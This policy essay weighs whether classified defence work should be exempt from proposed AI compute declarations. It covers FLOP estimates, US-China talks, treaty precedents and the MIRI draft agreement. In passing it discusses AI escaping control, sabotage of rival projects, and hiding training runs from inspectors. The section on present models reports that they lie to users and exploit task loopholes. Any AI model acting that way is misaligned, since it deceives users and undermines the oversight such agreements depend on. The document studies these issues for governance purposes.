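# Classified defence work as an exemption from AI compute declarations

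## Compute declarations and the claim of secret defence work

A compute declaration is a report in which a state tells the other parties to an agreement what AI hardware it has and what it used that hardware for. "Compute" means the processing capacity, or the total processing, used to train or run AI systems. No binding international agreement requires such a report today, and declarations and the limits on AI development that they would support have only been proposed. Anyone who drafts an agreement still has to decide what happens when a state accounts for most of its computing but makes a defence claim about the rest, saying that it served permitted military or intelligence work which the state cannot disclose. The claim may be honest, but a state that was breaking the agreement would also make it.

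### What a declaration would contain

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists what outsiders might one day check about a country's most advanced AI work. The list includes the number, location, energy consumption and computing power of the AI chips in use, the training data, and whether developers followed the protocols they had declared. It also includes the sector in which a system works, with the military as the Board's example.

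Such a declaration would list the address and operator of each large site, the number of chips of each type and the electrical power available to them. Chips differ considerably in speed, so states would need a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, which is the processing speed of one H100, a chip the US company Nvidia introduced in 2022. The declaration would also have to cover how the chips were used, above all how much of their time went to training and how much to inference.

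Training creates or changes a model. The computer works through a very large body of text or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs improve. Inference runs a finished model without changing its parameters, as when an analyst asks it to summarise a cable. Researchers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and inference takes about two. In practice, the two overlap. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a developer has the model attempt many problems and then trains it on the results, so much of the training run's arithmetic is inference.

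Counting the chips is the easier half of the job. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that chips are physical objects, that large projects concentrate them in big data centres, and that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips left the factory, and where the large shipments went, can compare a state's declaration with those figures. The Board adds that the computing needed to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade, which makes it hard to keep a serious programme small.

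The count misses some compute. The Board warns of smuggled chips, and of developers who rent capacity in another country to escape rules that depend on location. The US government has the same worry about its export controls. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the Commerce Department moved on 16 November 2026 to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese firms can rent computing without owning it.

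How chips are used is much harder to establish than how many there are, because the same chip can train a model in the morning and run one in the afternoon. A training run usually links thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, whereas inference can run on many small, largely independent groups. The Board describes add-on instruments that could detect this difference, such as tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the links between chips, but concedes that their main weakness is that they cannot attest to anything inside the computation. An inspector with such instruments might conclude that a site had been training a model, but could not tell whether it was a narrow model that sorts radar returns or a general-purpose system beyond the permitted size.

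The Board thinks outsiders could verify the split between training and inference now or soon, but it is less sure about the more robust methods that rivals would need. The Board reports that experts' estimates for verification hardware that could work between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Until such hardware exists, an agreement would rely heavily on states' own reports, which the Board says cannot replace outside oversight.

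Compute is unexplained when outsiders know that machines ran but have no adequate account of what they were used for. A state may declare a site but leave the entry for its use blank. A site's power consumption may indicate three months of heavy work while its logs cover only one. Or a foreign intelligence service may find a working data centre that no declaration lists.

### Twenty thousand chips for ninety days

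Suppose that a state declares a cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents. The other parties know from its power consumption that the cluster ran for 90 days, and the state gives no account of what it did. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Real workloads reach only part of that peak, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run training job. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

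20,000 × (990 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, would cap training runs at a tenth of that, 10^24 FLOP. The cluster performs about 7.9 × 10^18 operations a second and would pass that cap in about 35 hours.

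Thirty-five hours is 1.6% of the 90 days, so the state could hand over complete and truthful records for 98% of the period and still have had time for a training run at the limit. Any scheme that accepts a mostly complete account could miss such a run.

Different assumptions change the estimate, but the cluster would still reach the limit well within the unexplained three months. At 20% utilisation it would need 70 hours. If the engineers trained at 8-bit precision, which an H100 handles about twice as fast, it would need 17 or 18 hours.

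The chip count and electricity bill are consistent with either training or inference. If the cluster spent all 90 days on training, it could have trained a model with 100 billion parameters on about 100 trillion tokens, and the forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would need fewer than two trillion. If the cluster spent the whole period on inference, the same model could have read and written some 310 trillion tokens, or about 40 million a second, though this estimate is generous because inference seldom reaches 40% utilisation. An intelligence agency that runs intercepted messages, drone video and satellite pictures through a model around the clock might have a use for capacity on that order.

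When the other parties ask, the state replies that the work was defensive and classified.

### What is public about classified AI work

The reply could be true, at least about running models, since armed forces have many uses for them. War on the Rocks (2026), a US outlet on defence and strategy, lists intelligence collection and analysis, decision support, targeting recommendations, command and control, and routine office work among the military uses of AI, and cites recent battlefield use in Ukraine and the Middle East. Most of these uses involve running a model that has already been trained.

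In the United States the arrangements are partly public. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified settings and published some of the terms. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use the system for "all lawful purposes", within limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. OpenAI runs its own safety software around them, and some of its engineers and researchers with security clearances work alongside the government. An update of 2 March added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would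 not use the service without a new agreement.

All of this concerns inference. OpenAI does not describe training new models for the military, and it gives no number of chips, hours or operations from which an outsider could estimate how much compute the work uses. The arrangement would also complicate a declaration, because if the classified work runs in a commercial cloud, a company's accounts may combine secret computing with its ordinary business, and an exemption for "military sites" would not cover it. However, OpenAI says its own software lets it check independently whether the department keeps to certain limits, so at least one party outside the government can see something of how the models are used.

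Governments also have their own computers. The US nuclear weapons laboratories have run some of the world's largest supercomputers for decades, mainly to simulate warheads. In January 2025 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that they would install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for scientists at three of these laboratories. This also involves using an already trained model, but on government hardware, where a foreign inspector would encounter nuclear secrets as well as AI ones.

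Less is public about China. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its adversaries. His remark does not indicate how many chips the army uses for this, or whether it trains large models itself or adapts existing ones from Chinese companies.

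Public evidence therefore supports some claims of secret defence work better than others. If a state said its 20,000 chips had been running models for its analysts, it would be describing something that at least one major military is known to do, though perhaps on a smaller scale. There is far less public evidence of states training very large models for defence, but it is hard to say how much weight this deserves, because a government with a classified training programme would have every reason not to announce it. Outsiders also do not know how much secret military computing is normal, so they cannot tell whether 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a quarter would be ordinary or absurd.

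### The US-China talks of 2026

China and the United States, the two countries whose declarations would matter most, agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to War on the Rocks. Their talks on AI in the autumn of 2026 were broader but stayed far short of declarations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that a round of trade negotiations had included the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met at the White House, and both governments announced a standing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, quotes the two announcements, which are nearly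 identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Neither quoted passage includes a duty to declare hardware.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for using the incident channel or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A state reluctant to tell a rival about an accident will be much more reluctant to give it an inventory of its military computing.

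US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the talks on the American side, has described the purpose as a move from opacity towards transparency between the two leading AI powers. War on the Rocks accepts that description but notes that the dialogue and the channel have no enforcement or verification mechanism. It therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps between rivals to reduce misunderstanding, rather than as arms control. Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop supplying the information about its armed forces that European states exchange under the Vienna Document.

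The presidents met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks and says that AI must always remain under human control. The account does not mention military decisions.

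Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that both presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted by The Straits Times. VOA reported that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, so it rests on one participant's description. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to settle which operations count as major. Even a written version would not cover compute, since a state could keep a human in charge of every military decision and still train a model of any size.

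The presidents will next meet on 14 and 15 December, alongside the G20 summit in Miami, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), which reports new trade disputes beforehand but nothing on AI. There is little reason to expect the meeting to produce compute declarations. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

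### Three positions on the defence claim

No treaty exists, so the treatment of classified defence work in compute declarations remains an open design question. There are three options. The first is to exclude defence and national security work from the agreement entirely, on the grounds that the major military powers would otherwise stay out. The second is to count all large-scale compute, including military compute, because a state could use a secret exemption to carry out the training run that the agreement forbids. The third is an intermediate option, a limited exemption modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state could do declared defensive work up to a fixed quantity, and inspectors could check it under rules that let the state protect unrelated secrets.

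## The case for leaving defence work outside the agreement

An exclusion clause would put defence and national security work outside the agreement's duties, so the state with 20,000 unexplained chips would not have to account for them to the other parties. It might leave the site off its declaration, or list it and write "defence" in the column for use. In either case, the inquiry would end once the state said the chips were for defence.

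The exemption for classified defence work is a loophole, but its supporters would argue that a treaty with a known gap is better than no treaty.

### What a declaration would give away

Monitoring good enough to catch a forbidden training run would also reveal a lot about permitted work. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a US-China agreement under which each side would declare its training runs above a set size. To check that a run stayed below that threshold, he writes, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, how the chips are connected, how busy they are, the network traffic and details of the training. The same information could show how quickly a state can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which facilities support national security work. Even totals alone could reveal something if a rival compared them with satellite images, hiring and chip shipments.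 The rival could also keep the data and analyse it again with better AI.

Daley wants monitoring that separates information about compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what the monitor collected. He does not conclude that defence work should stay outside the agreement, but he concedes that nobody knows whether such monitoring could work against a hostile state. A supporter of exclusion can use that concession, because an intelligence agency would have to open its operations before anyone had shown that the safeguards worked.

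A list of sites and capacities has military value even if it doesn't reveal what the machines compute. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, urge states to improve their ability to disable rivals' AI projects by cyberattack, and they discuss attacks on cooling systems, power plants and the data centres themselves. Any defence ministry that takes such proposals seriously will hesitate to hand over addresses. A rival's satellites have probably found most of the large sites already, so the addresses alone may add little, but a full declaration would also show which sites the armed forces depend on. An enemy could use that information to choose its first targets in a war.

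Including defence work could also make the agreement harder to ratify. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, which approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, only seven more than the minimum. A treaty that let Chinese inspectors ask about the National Security Agency's computers would presumably get fewer votes. China publishes less about its military computing than the United States does, and would have at least as much to lose from inspection.

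The nuclear test ban of 1963 is the best precedent for accepting a partial agreement. Daley recounts that the Soviet Union had offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The talks on a complete ban failed, and later that year the governments signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection. The treaty ended American, Soviet and British testing in the atmosphere and greatly reduced radioactive fallout, though the two superpowers went on testing underground for more than a quarter of a century.

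The argument could be strong. Suppose that a narrow treaty has a 70% chance of coming into force and a broad one has a 10% chance (both numbers are invented). The narrow treaty is then the better bet even if it removes only slightly more than one-seventh of the danger that the broad one would remove.

Whether an AI agreement could leave out defence work and still achieve its aim depends on what that aim is. The partial test ban could limit fallout almost completely because it covered the tests that caused most of it. An AI agreement that left out defence could perhaps be similarly effective if its aim were to slow a commercial race between companies. If the aim is to stop anyone from training a model beyond a certain size, the exclusion is much more damaging, because the risks of such a model do not depend on who paid for it.

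### Exclusion is the norm in AI law

Supporters can also point out that lawmakers have so far nearly always left military AI out of AI laws. The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed example. Article 2(3), as given in the European Union's *Article 2 Scope*, exempts AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. It also covers systems that are not sold or operated in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively for those purposes. The main limit is the word "exclusively". If a hospital buys a system that an army also uses, the Act still governs the hospital's use.

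The exclusion grew during the negotiations. The European Commission had proposed to leave out only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a proposal for amendments by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society group, reproduces that wording. The final text added defence and national security. Lawmakers kept the exclusion when they amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

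The AI Act's exclusion for national security has proved hard to apply even within Europe. According to a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, it is difficult to distinguish national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it covers. For example, a police force and an intelligence service may use the same software on the same suspect.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention treats national security and national defence differently (Council of Europe, 2024). Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it conducts them consistently with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for its democratic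 institutions. Article 3(4) excludes defence without any such conditions: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

The Council of Europe adds in its explanatory report that when a system has both security and other uses, the convention still covers the other uses. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, nonetheless calls Article 3(2) a blanket exemption and notes that it applies whatever type of entity does the work. "Blanket" is a little strong because the exemption has conditions, but Article 3 does not appoint anyone to decide whether a party has met them.

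The defence paragraph is weaker evidence for exclusion than it appears, because the drafters took its wording from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which excludes national defence from the organisation's remit. According to Forde (2021), in *Council of Europe at 72*, governments relied on that rule in 1950 to reject Winston Churchill's call for a European army. The paragraph therefore reflects an old limit on what the organisation may do, and does not show that governments considered military AI and found it impossible to regulate.

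The UN General Assembly made a similar exclusion in August 2025, when it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and limited its work to the non-military domain. The panel's 40 experts assess research on AI's risks and benefits. Under their present mandate, they could not advise on whether a defence ministry's account of its computing was plausible.

These examples show what governments will sign, which matters, but they are weaker evidence of what a compute agreement could safely leave out. The AI Act mostly regulates products that reach a market, and the Council of Europe convention protects people's rights against the use of AI. Both can achieve much of their purpose without covering militaries, but a limit on training has to cover everyone able to train AI models, including militaries.

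The EU's reasoning for excluding military AI from its AI Act also points away from excluding defence work from a compute agreement. *Recital 24* of the Act bases the exclusion partly on the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and partly on the fact that public international law already governs defence. An EU statute can leave military AI to international law. But a treaty on AI compute would itself be international law, so if it excluded defence work, there would be no other body of law to cover it.

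### Two exclusions where inspectors already work

Weapons treaties are a closer comparison, because they have inspectors and declarations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed a large secret programme in Iraq, the agency's members drew up a Model Additional Protocol, which requires broader declarations and gives inspectors access to more places. The United States signed its own version in 1998 and brought it into force in 2009.

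The American version of the protocol has a clause that the model lacks. As quoted by the NRC, which regulates US civilian nuclear sites, the clause says the United States will apply the protocol except where this would give the agency access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to locations or information associated with them. In *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, Powell (2002), then secretary of state, sent the president the protocol for submission to the Senate, along with an article-by-article analysis. According to the analysis, the United States has "sole discretion" over when the exclusion applies, and will have undeclared nuclear material and activities, including some at civilian locations. The analysis adds that the agency "knows and accepts" this.

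The Department of Defense has used the exclusion broadly. Under an internal instruction, it does not declare any current or former site of direct national security significance, or make such a site eligible for the agency's access. The department's procurement rules set a separate procedure for contractors. When a company notifies the department that it must report an activity under the protocol, the programme manager either assesses whether and how inspectors could have access or writes a justification for excluding them. The Department of Defense (2008) expected about 300 such notices a year, each taking roughly an hour's work. That figure covers all notices, so it does not show how often managers kept inspectors out.

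Congress went further on wide-area environmental sampling, which means collecting air, water or soil over a large area to look for traces of nuclear work. The U.S. Code's *Application of national security exclusion to wide-area environmental sampling* forbids it at any US location unless the president first reports to Congress that it meets certain conditions. One condition is that the sampling will not give the agency access to anything of direct national security significance. The national security exclusion still leaves work to declare under the protocol. At one federal nuclear laboratory, most of the research concerned the civilian fuel cycle, and most of that research had to be declared.

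Supporters point to what the United States obtained in return. Powell told the president that the American signature had been a significant factor in many other states' early decisions to accept the protocol, and that 61 had signed by March 2002. He also said that an earlier American offer to open civilian plants to inspection, with a similar exclusion, had persuaded countries such as Germany and Japan to accept the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both had feared that inspections would put their industries at a commercial disadvantage. Hirsch (2004) repeats the argument and adds that access to American sites would help the agency develop better tools for use in other countries. Powell was arguing for ratification, so he had reason to stress the benefits, but a partial American commitment plausibly brought in more states than no commitment would have.

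The comparison breaks down because the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. Powell noted that the protocol contained no arms control or disarmament undertakings. NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear security, likewise describes the American protocol as similar in wording to the model but very different in purpose (NTI 2021). States without nuclear weapons, which the system does restrain, received no such exclusion. An AI agreement built the same way would let the United States and China keep their defence computing secret while everyone else declared theirs. That might help to stop the most advanced AI from spreading to more countries, but it would not limit the two states most likely to build it.

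The other exclusion concerns a treaty that does bind the United States. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can ask for a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The host may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, but has no right to refuse the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 nevertheless lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection may threaten national security interests.

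No other member agreed to this. A state cannot use its own statutes to excuse a breach of a treaty, so a president who refused a challenge inspection would probably put the United States in breach. The IAEA, by contrast, had accepted the exclusion in the nuclear protocol in writing. Both provisions still leave the decision to the state that benefits from secrecy, although courts have not always accepted such a state's decision as final.

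There is no public record of a president using the 1998 power, but there was little occasion to use it, because no member asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Critics in the arms control field said that other governments would copy the provision, and that a country with something to hide could then cite the American precedent to turn inspectors away. The Act may have made no difference, or it may have helped persuade members that challenging a powerful state was pointless.

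The risk that other states will copy an exemption seems greater for AI, because the agreement would be a bargain between a few close rivals. If the United States reserved the right to refuse any inspection, China would have good reason to do the same, and each would have to assume the other would use that right.

### When the developer works for the ministry

The most serious objection to exclusion is that it may exempt the activity the agreement exists to limit. Hendrycks and colleagues argue against a voluntary pause in AI development that would begin when a model showed hazardous abilities, such as hacking, because militaries want those abilities. If so, a defence ministry is among the most likely places for a forbidden training run, and an exclusion clause would leave it free to start one.

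The ministry would not need its own laboratory. Four leading American developers already have defence contracts. If the company that owns the 20,000 chips signed a research contract with its government, and the agreement borrowed the EU's phrase about the type of entity, the exclusion would cover the contracted work in the company's data centre. The company could exceed the proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half, deliver the model to the ministry and keep whatever its engineers had learned.

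A careful drafter might also borrow the word "exclusively", so that the exclusion would lapse once the company used the model commercially. That condition works tolerably well for products, since a sale leaves evidence. But to establish that a training run had an exclusively military purpose, someone would have to look at the contract, the training data and what later happened to the model, and the exclusion would prevent them from doing so.

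The clause would also give any company that wanted to exceed the limit a reason to find a military sponsor, and a government that wanted its companies to stay ahead a reason to provide one. This weakens the numerical case for a narrow treaty. Suppose that at signature the treaty removes half of the danger that a broad treaty would remove, well above the required one-seventh. If developers then move four-fifths of the forbidden work it covered into defence contracts, its share falls to a tenth. Even if every party complies, the narrow treaty is then a worse choice than pursuing a broad treaty that is unlikely to be agreed.

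Excluding defence work also might not make ratification easier. It would reassure legislators who fear exposing their own country's secrets, but alarm those who fear that the other side will cheat. Daley warns that domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining uncertainty to call the whole agreement unverifiable. In 1999, the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, and many opponents said that other countries could test in secret. Critics of an AI treaty would have a stronger argument than those opponents did if the treaty openly permitted secret military training.

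### Spies and saboteurs in place of inspectors

A supporter of excluding defence work can accept all this and still argue that states have other ways to restrain each other's armies. Their intelligence services would watch for dangerous military projects, and fear of other states' response would deter governments from starting them.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer the most developed version of this idea, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect that a state would disable a rival's AI project if it saw the rival approaching decisive superiority or about to lose control of a system. It would start with espionage and could escalate to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data, then to open cyberattacks and finally to missiles. They think defence would be very difficult, because a data centre above ground cannot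 withstand hypersonic missiles and one deep underground might take three to five times as long to build. Since every state would know this, none would try for a monopoly, even without "lengthy treaty negotiations".

How well this would fill the gap depends heavily on the size of the project. On the earlier assumptions about speed and utilisation, a state would need about 325,000 H100-equivalents to finish a run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the proposed cap, in 90 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 450 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized power station produces. Foreign intelligence services would have a good chance of finding a site like that while it was under construction. The cluster of 20,000 chips would need about 28 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data centre, and it could reach the cap over a weekend. Deterrence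 might therefore stop a very large military project but miss many smaller ones that the agreement would forbid. That may be enough if only the very large projects are dangerous, but in that case the cap is lower than it needs to be.

Spies would also have to learn what the machines were doing. Hendrycks and colleagues say an unknown flaw in an office messaging program or a phone would be enough to get into most AI companies. A classified military network should be considerably harder to penetrate, and the exclusion would encourage states to move their most sensitive work there. Daley says an inspection system that detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning, and the same is true of espionage.

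A government that saw a rival's military cluster running at full capacity might be seeing a forbidden training run or analysts reading intercepted cables. If it wrongly assumed it was a training run and sabotaged the cluster, it would have attacked a rival's intelligence service in peacetime. It would also have no legal grounds for complaint, because it had agreed in the treaty to exempt defence computing.

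Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that states relying on espionage alone could attack a data centre that only runs consumer services. To prevent this, they want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand transparency from their rivals, including inspections. They also suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a site and report whether it was complying without revealing classified material. On their account, deterrence therefore needs some inspection, most of all at the military sites that an exclusion clause would close to inspectors.

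## The case for counting all compute, military included

The opposite view is that an agreement should count every large cluster, whoever runs it, and that no purpose should excuse a prohibited training run. States could still use AI chips for defence. But a state that left 20,000 of them unexplained for 90 days could not settle the matter by saying only that they were for defence.

Weapons treaties often allow work with a protective purpose. For example, a government laboratory may make a little nerve agent to test gas masks. The reasoning is that the danger lies mainly in how people intend to use the material, since a small amount handled by careful chemists threatens almost nobody. Supporters of counting all compute think this reasoning fails for advanced AI, because a system that escaped its developers' control would be dangerous whatever they had built it for.

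### Danger without intent

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out both the argument and a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. They fear artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The definition depends on what a system could do, so it applies regardless of why the system is built.

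Their technical point is that a model's behaviour comes from training, which sets hundreds of billions of parameters or more, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can read from those parameters how the model will act in unfamiliar circumstances, or edit them by hand to give it a particular goal. A ministry that wants a purely defensive system may therefore end up with one that behaves differently, and may not find out in time.

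A rule about intentions also does little to prevent accidents. Scher and colleagues compare their draft agreement with the international protocol on blinding laser weapons, which covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people. Someone who produces a blinding laser by accident does not break that protocol. The draft agreement would require states to refrain from any work that moves materially towards superintelligence, whether or not they were trying to build it.

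The risk of accidents alone does not rule out an exception for protective work. The Biological Weapons Convention permits such work, even though germs can escape from a laboratory that keeps them for vaccine research. The case against a similar exception for AI depends on an AI accident being far worse, or far harder to contain, than a laboratory leak, and experts disagree about whether it would be. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. The survey measures only opinions, but treaty negotiators would have little better evidence.

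The "purpose" of a training run can mean either the motive for it or the model's application. An outsider can infer almost nothing about how dangerous a model will be from a motive such as national defence. The application is more informative. A model that only sorts radar returns is unlikely to escape anyone's control, while a general-purpose model that a military trains to hack and to act on its own may be riskier than a commercial one. An agreement could therefore make allowances for narrow systems without giving defence work special treatment.

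The argument is weaker for people who worry mainly about misuse. If the danger is that somebody will use a powerful model against others, then who holds the model matters a great deal, and each government trusts its own army more than a rival's. But an exemption that covers the Pentagon would also cover the People's Liberation Army, so a government that fears misuse still has a reason to want both counted.

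### Faults in present models

Current models provide some evidence that developers cannot reliably make their systems behave as intended. Scher and colleagues point out that models sometimes lie to users or complete a task by exploiting a loophole, although their developers try to prevent both. Users can also fairly easily word a request so that a model gives an answer its developer has tried to block.

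Scher and colleagues treat these faults as a warning, because developers who cannot yet solve the easier problems seem unlikely to solve the harder ones before somebody builds a superintelligence. None of the faults shows that a model could escape permanently.

Secrecy could make such faults harder to find. Some of the studies that Scher and colleagues cite were done by people outside the companies that built the models. Outsiders could not test a classified model in the same way, so the staff working on it would have to find any faults themselves.

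### Secrecy as a safeguard

A defence ministry might reply that secrecy makes some dangerous work safer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over two years. Publishing better methods adds to this trend, and a developer who releases a model's parameters cannot recall them. A military laboratory that keeps its results secret avoids both risks. For instance, a study of how to hide a training run from inspectors would help inspectors, but publishing it would also help cheats.

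The draft relies on secrecy in places. Article VIII would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide, and Scher and colleagues cite as precedent the American rule that information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it. The agreement's technical agency, the Coalition Technical Body, could test new models, and MIRI's *Summary* says the details of those tests would stay secret unless the agency's head thought releasing them was necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction.

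Supporters of counting all compute can therefore accept keeping some work secret from the public while objecting to hiding it from inspectors. But under this draft, information given to inspectors is hard to keep from a rival, because the technical body "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC". Although Article XIII keeps the models themselves from other parties, most of what American officials told the technical body about a Pentagon cluster would reach the Chinese government, and the U.S. government would learn as much about Chinese clusters.

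*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a more discreet arrangement in which the agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. A defence ministry could tolerate that more easily, provided it trusted the agency's staff.

### The limits and the register

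Under the MIRI draft, a state may train models freely below 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, it must report the run beforehand and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP. On the earlier assumptions, the cluster of 20,000 chips would cross the 10^22 threshold in about 21 minutes.

Armed forces might care more about the draft's limit on "post-training", which covers any further training of a model that existed before the agreement and is prohibited above 10^23 FLOP. This is because a ministry is more likely to adapt a commercial model to its own documents than to build one from nothing. At six operations per parameter for each token, it could train a model of 100 billion parameters on about 17 billion tokens before it had to report, and on about 170 billion before it reached the ban. Seventeen billion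 tokens is more than ten billion words, so a good deal of military training would need no approval.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the upper limit low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by then between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. A defence training run slightly over the limit would probably be harmless with present methods. They would still prohibit it because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and because they want a margin in case methods improve. An army would therefore sometimes have to give up a useful and harmless model.

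The limits would achieve little if states could hide their chips. Article V gives each state 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register lists each cluster's location, the number and type of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States must update it at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is why they don't require states to register smaller groups of chips.

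The draft requires military hardware to be registered too. Its examples of a covered cluster include "every supercomputer", so the machines that American laboratories use to simulate warheads would count. Three eight-chip servers in one building would also qualify. An army that wanted to take three such servers into the field would have to keep them at a declared facility and, except in an emergency, give 14 days' notice before moving them.

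### Motives and exceptions

Under Article II(2)(a), AI development that breaks the limits without the technical body's authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A ministry that trained a forbidden model to defend its networks would be treated as if it were trying to build a superintelligence, and the draft provides no way to rebut the assumption. Article XII lets other states respond to work aimed at superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes.

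However, the assumption applies only once someone has established that a run broke the limits. If the other parties know only that 20,000 chips drew power for 90 days, they cannot tell whether the chips were used for training or inference, and Article II(2)(a) does not help them. Courts that hear state secrecy claims face a similar problem in deciding who must prove what.

Article IV(4) of the draft lets the technical body authorise safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe, even above 10^24 FLOP. Defence is not listed, though a narrow military system, such as the radar model, might count as another safe activity. The United States or China could still veto the decision, and the technical body would oversee any run above the limit. A state would therefore have to reveal its defence work to get permission for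 it.

A state would also have to reveal classified training data. For any run in the monitored range, it would have to give the technical body all its code and supervised access to all its data. The body's staff could examine the data on site but not take copies, and a log would record what they opened. Scher and colleagues list classified data among the material these precautions should protect, alongside health records and trade secrets. If the state shows too little, the technical body could refuse the run.

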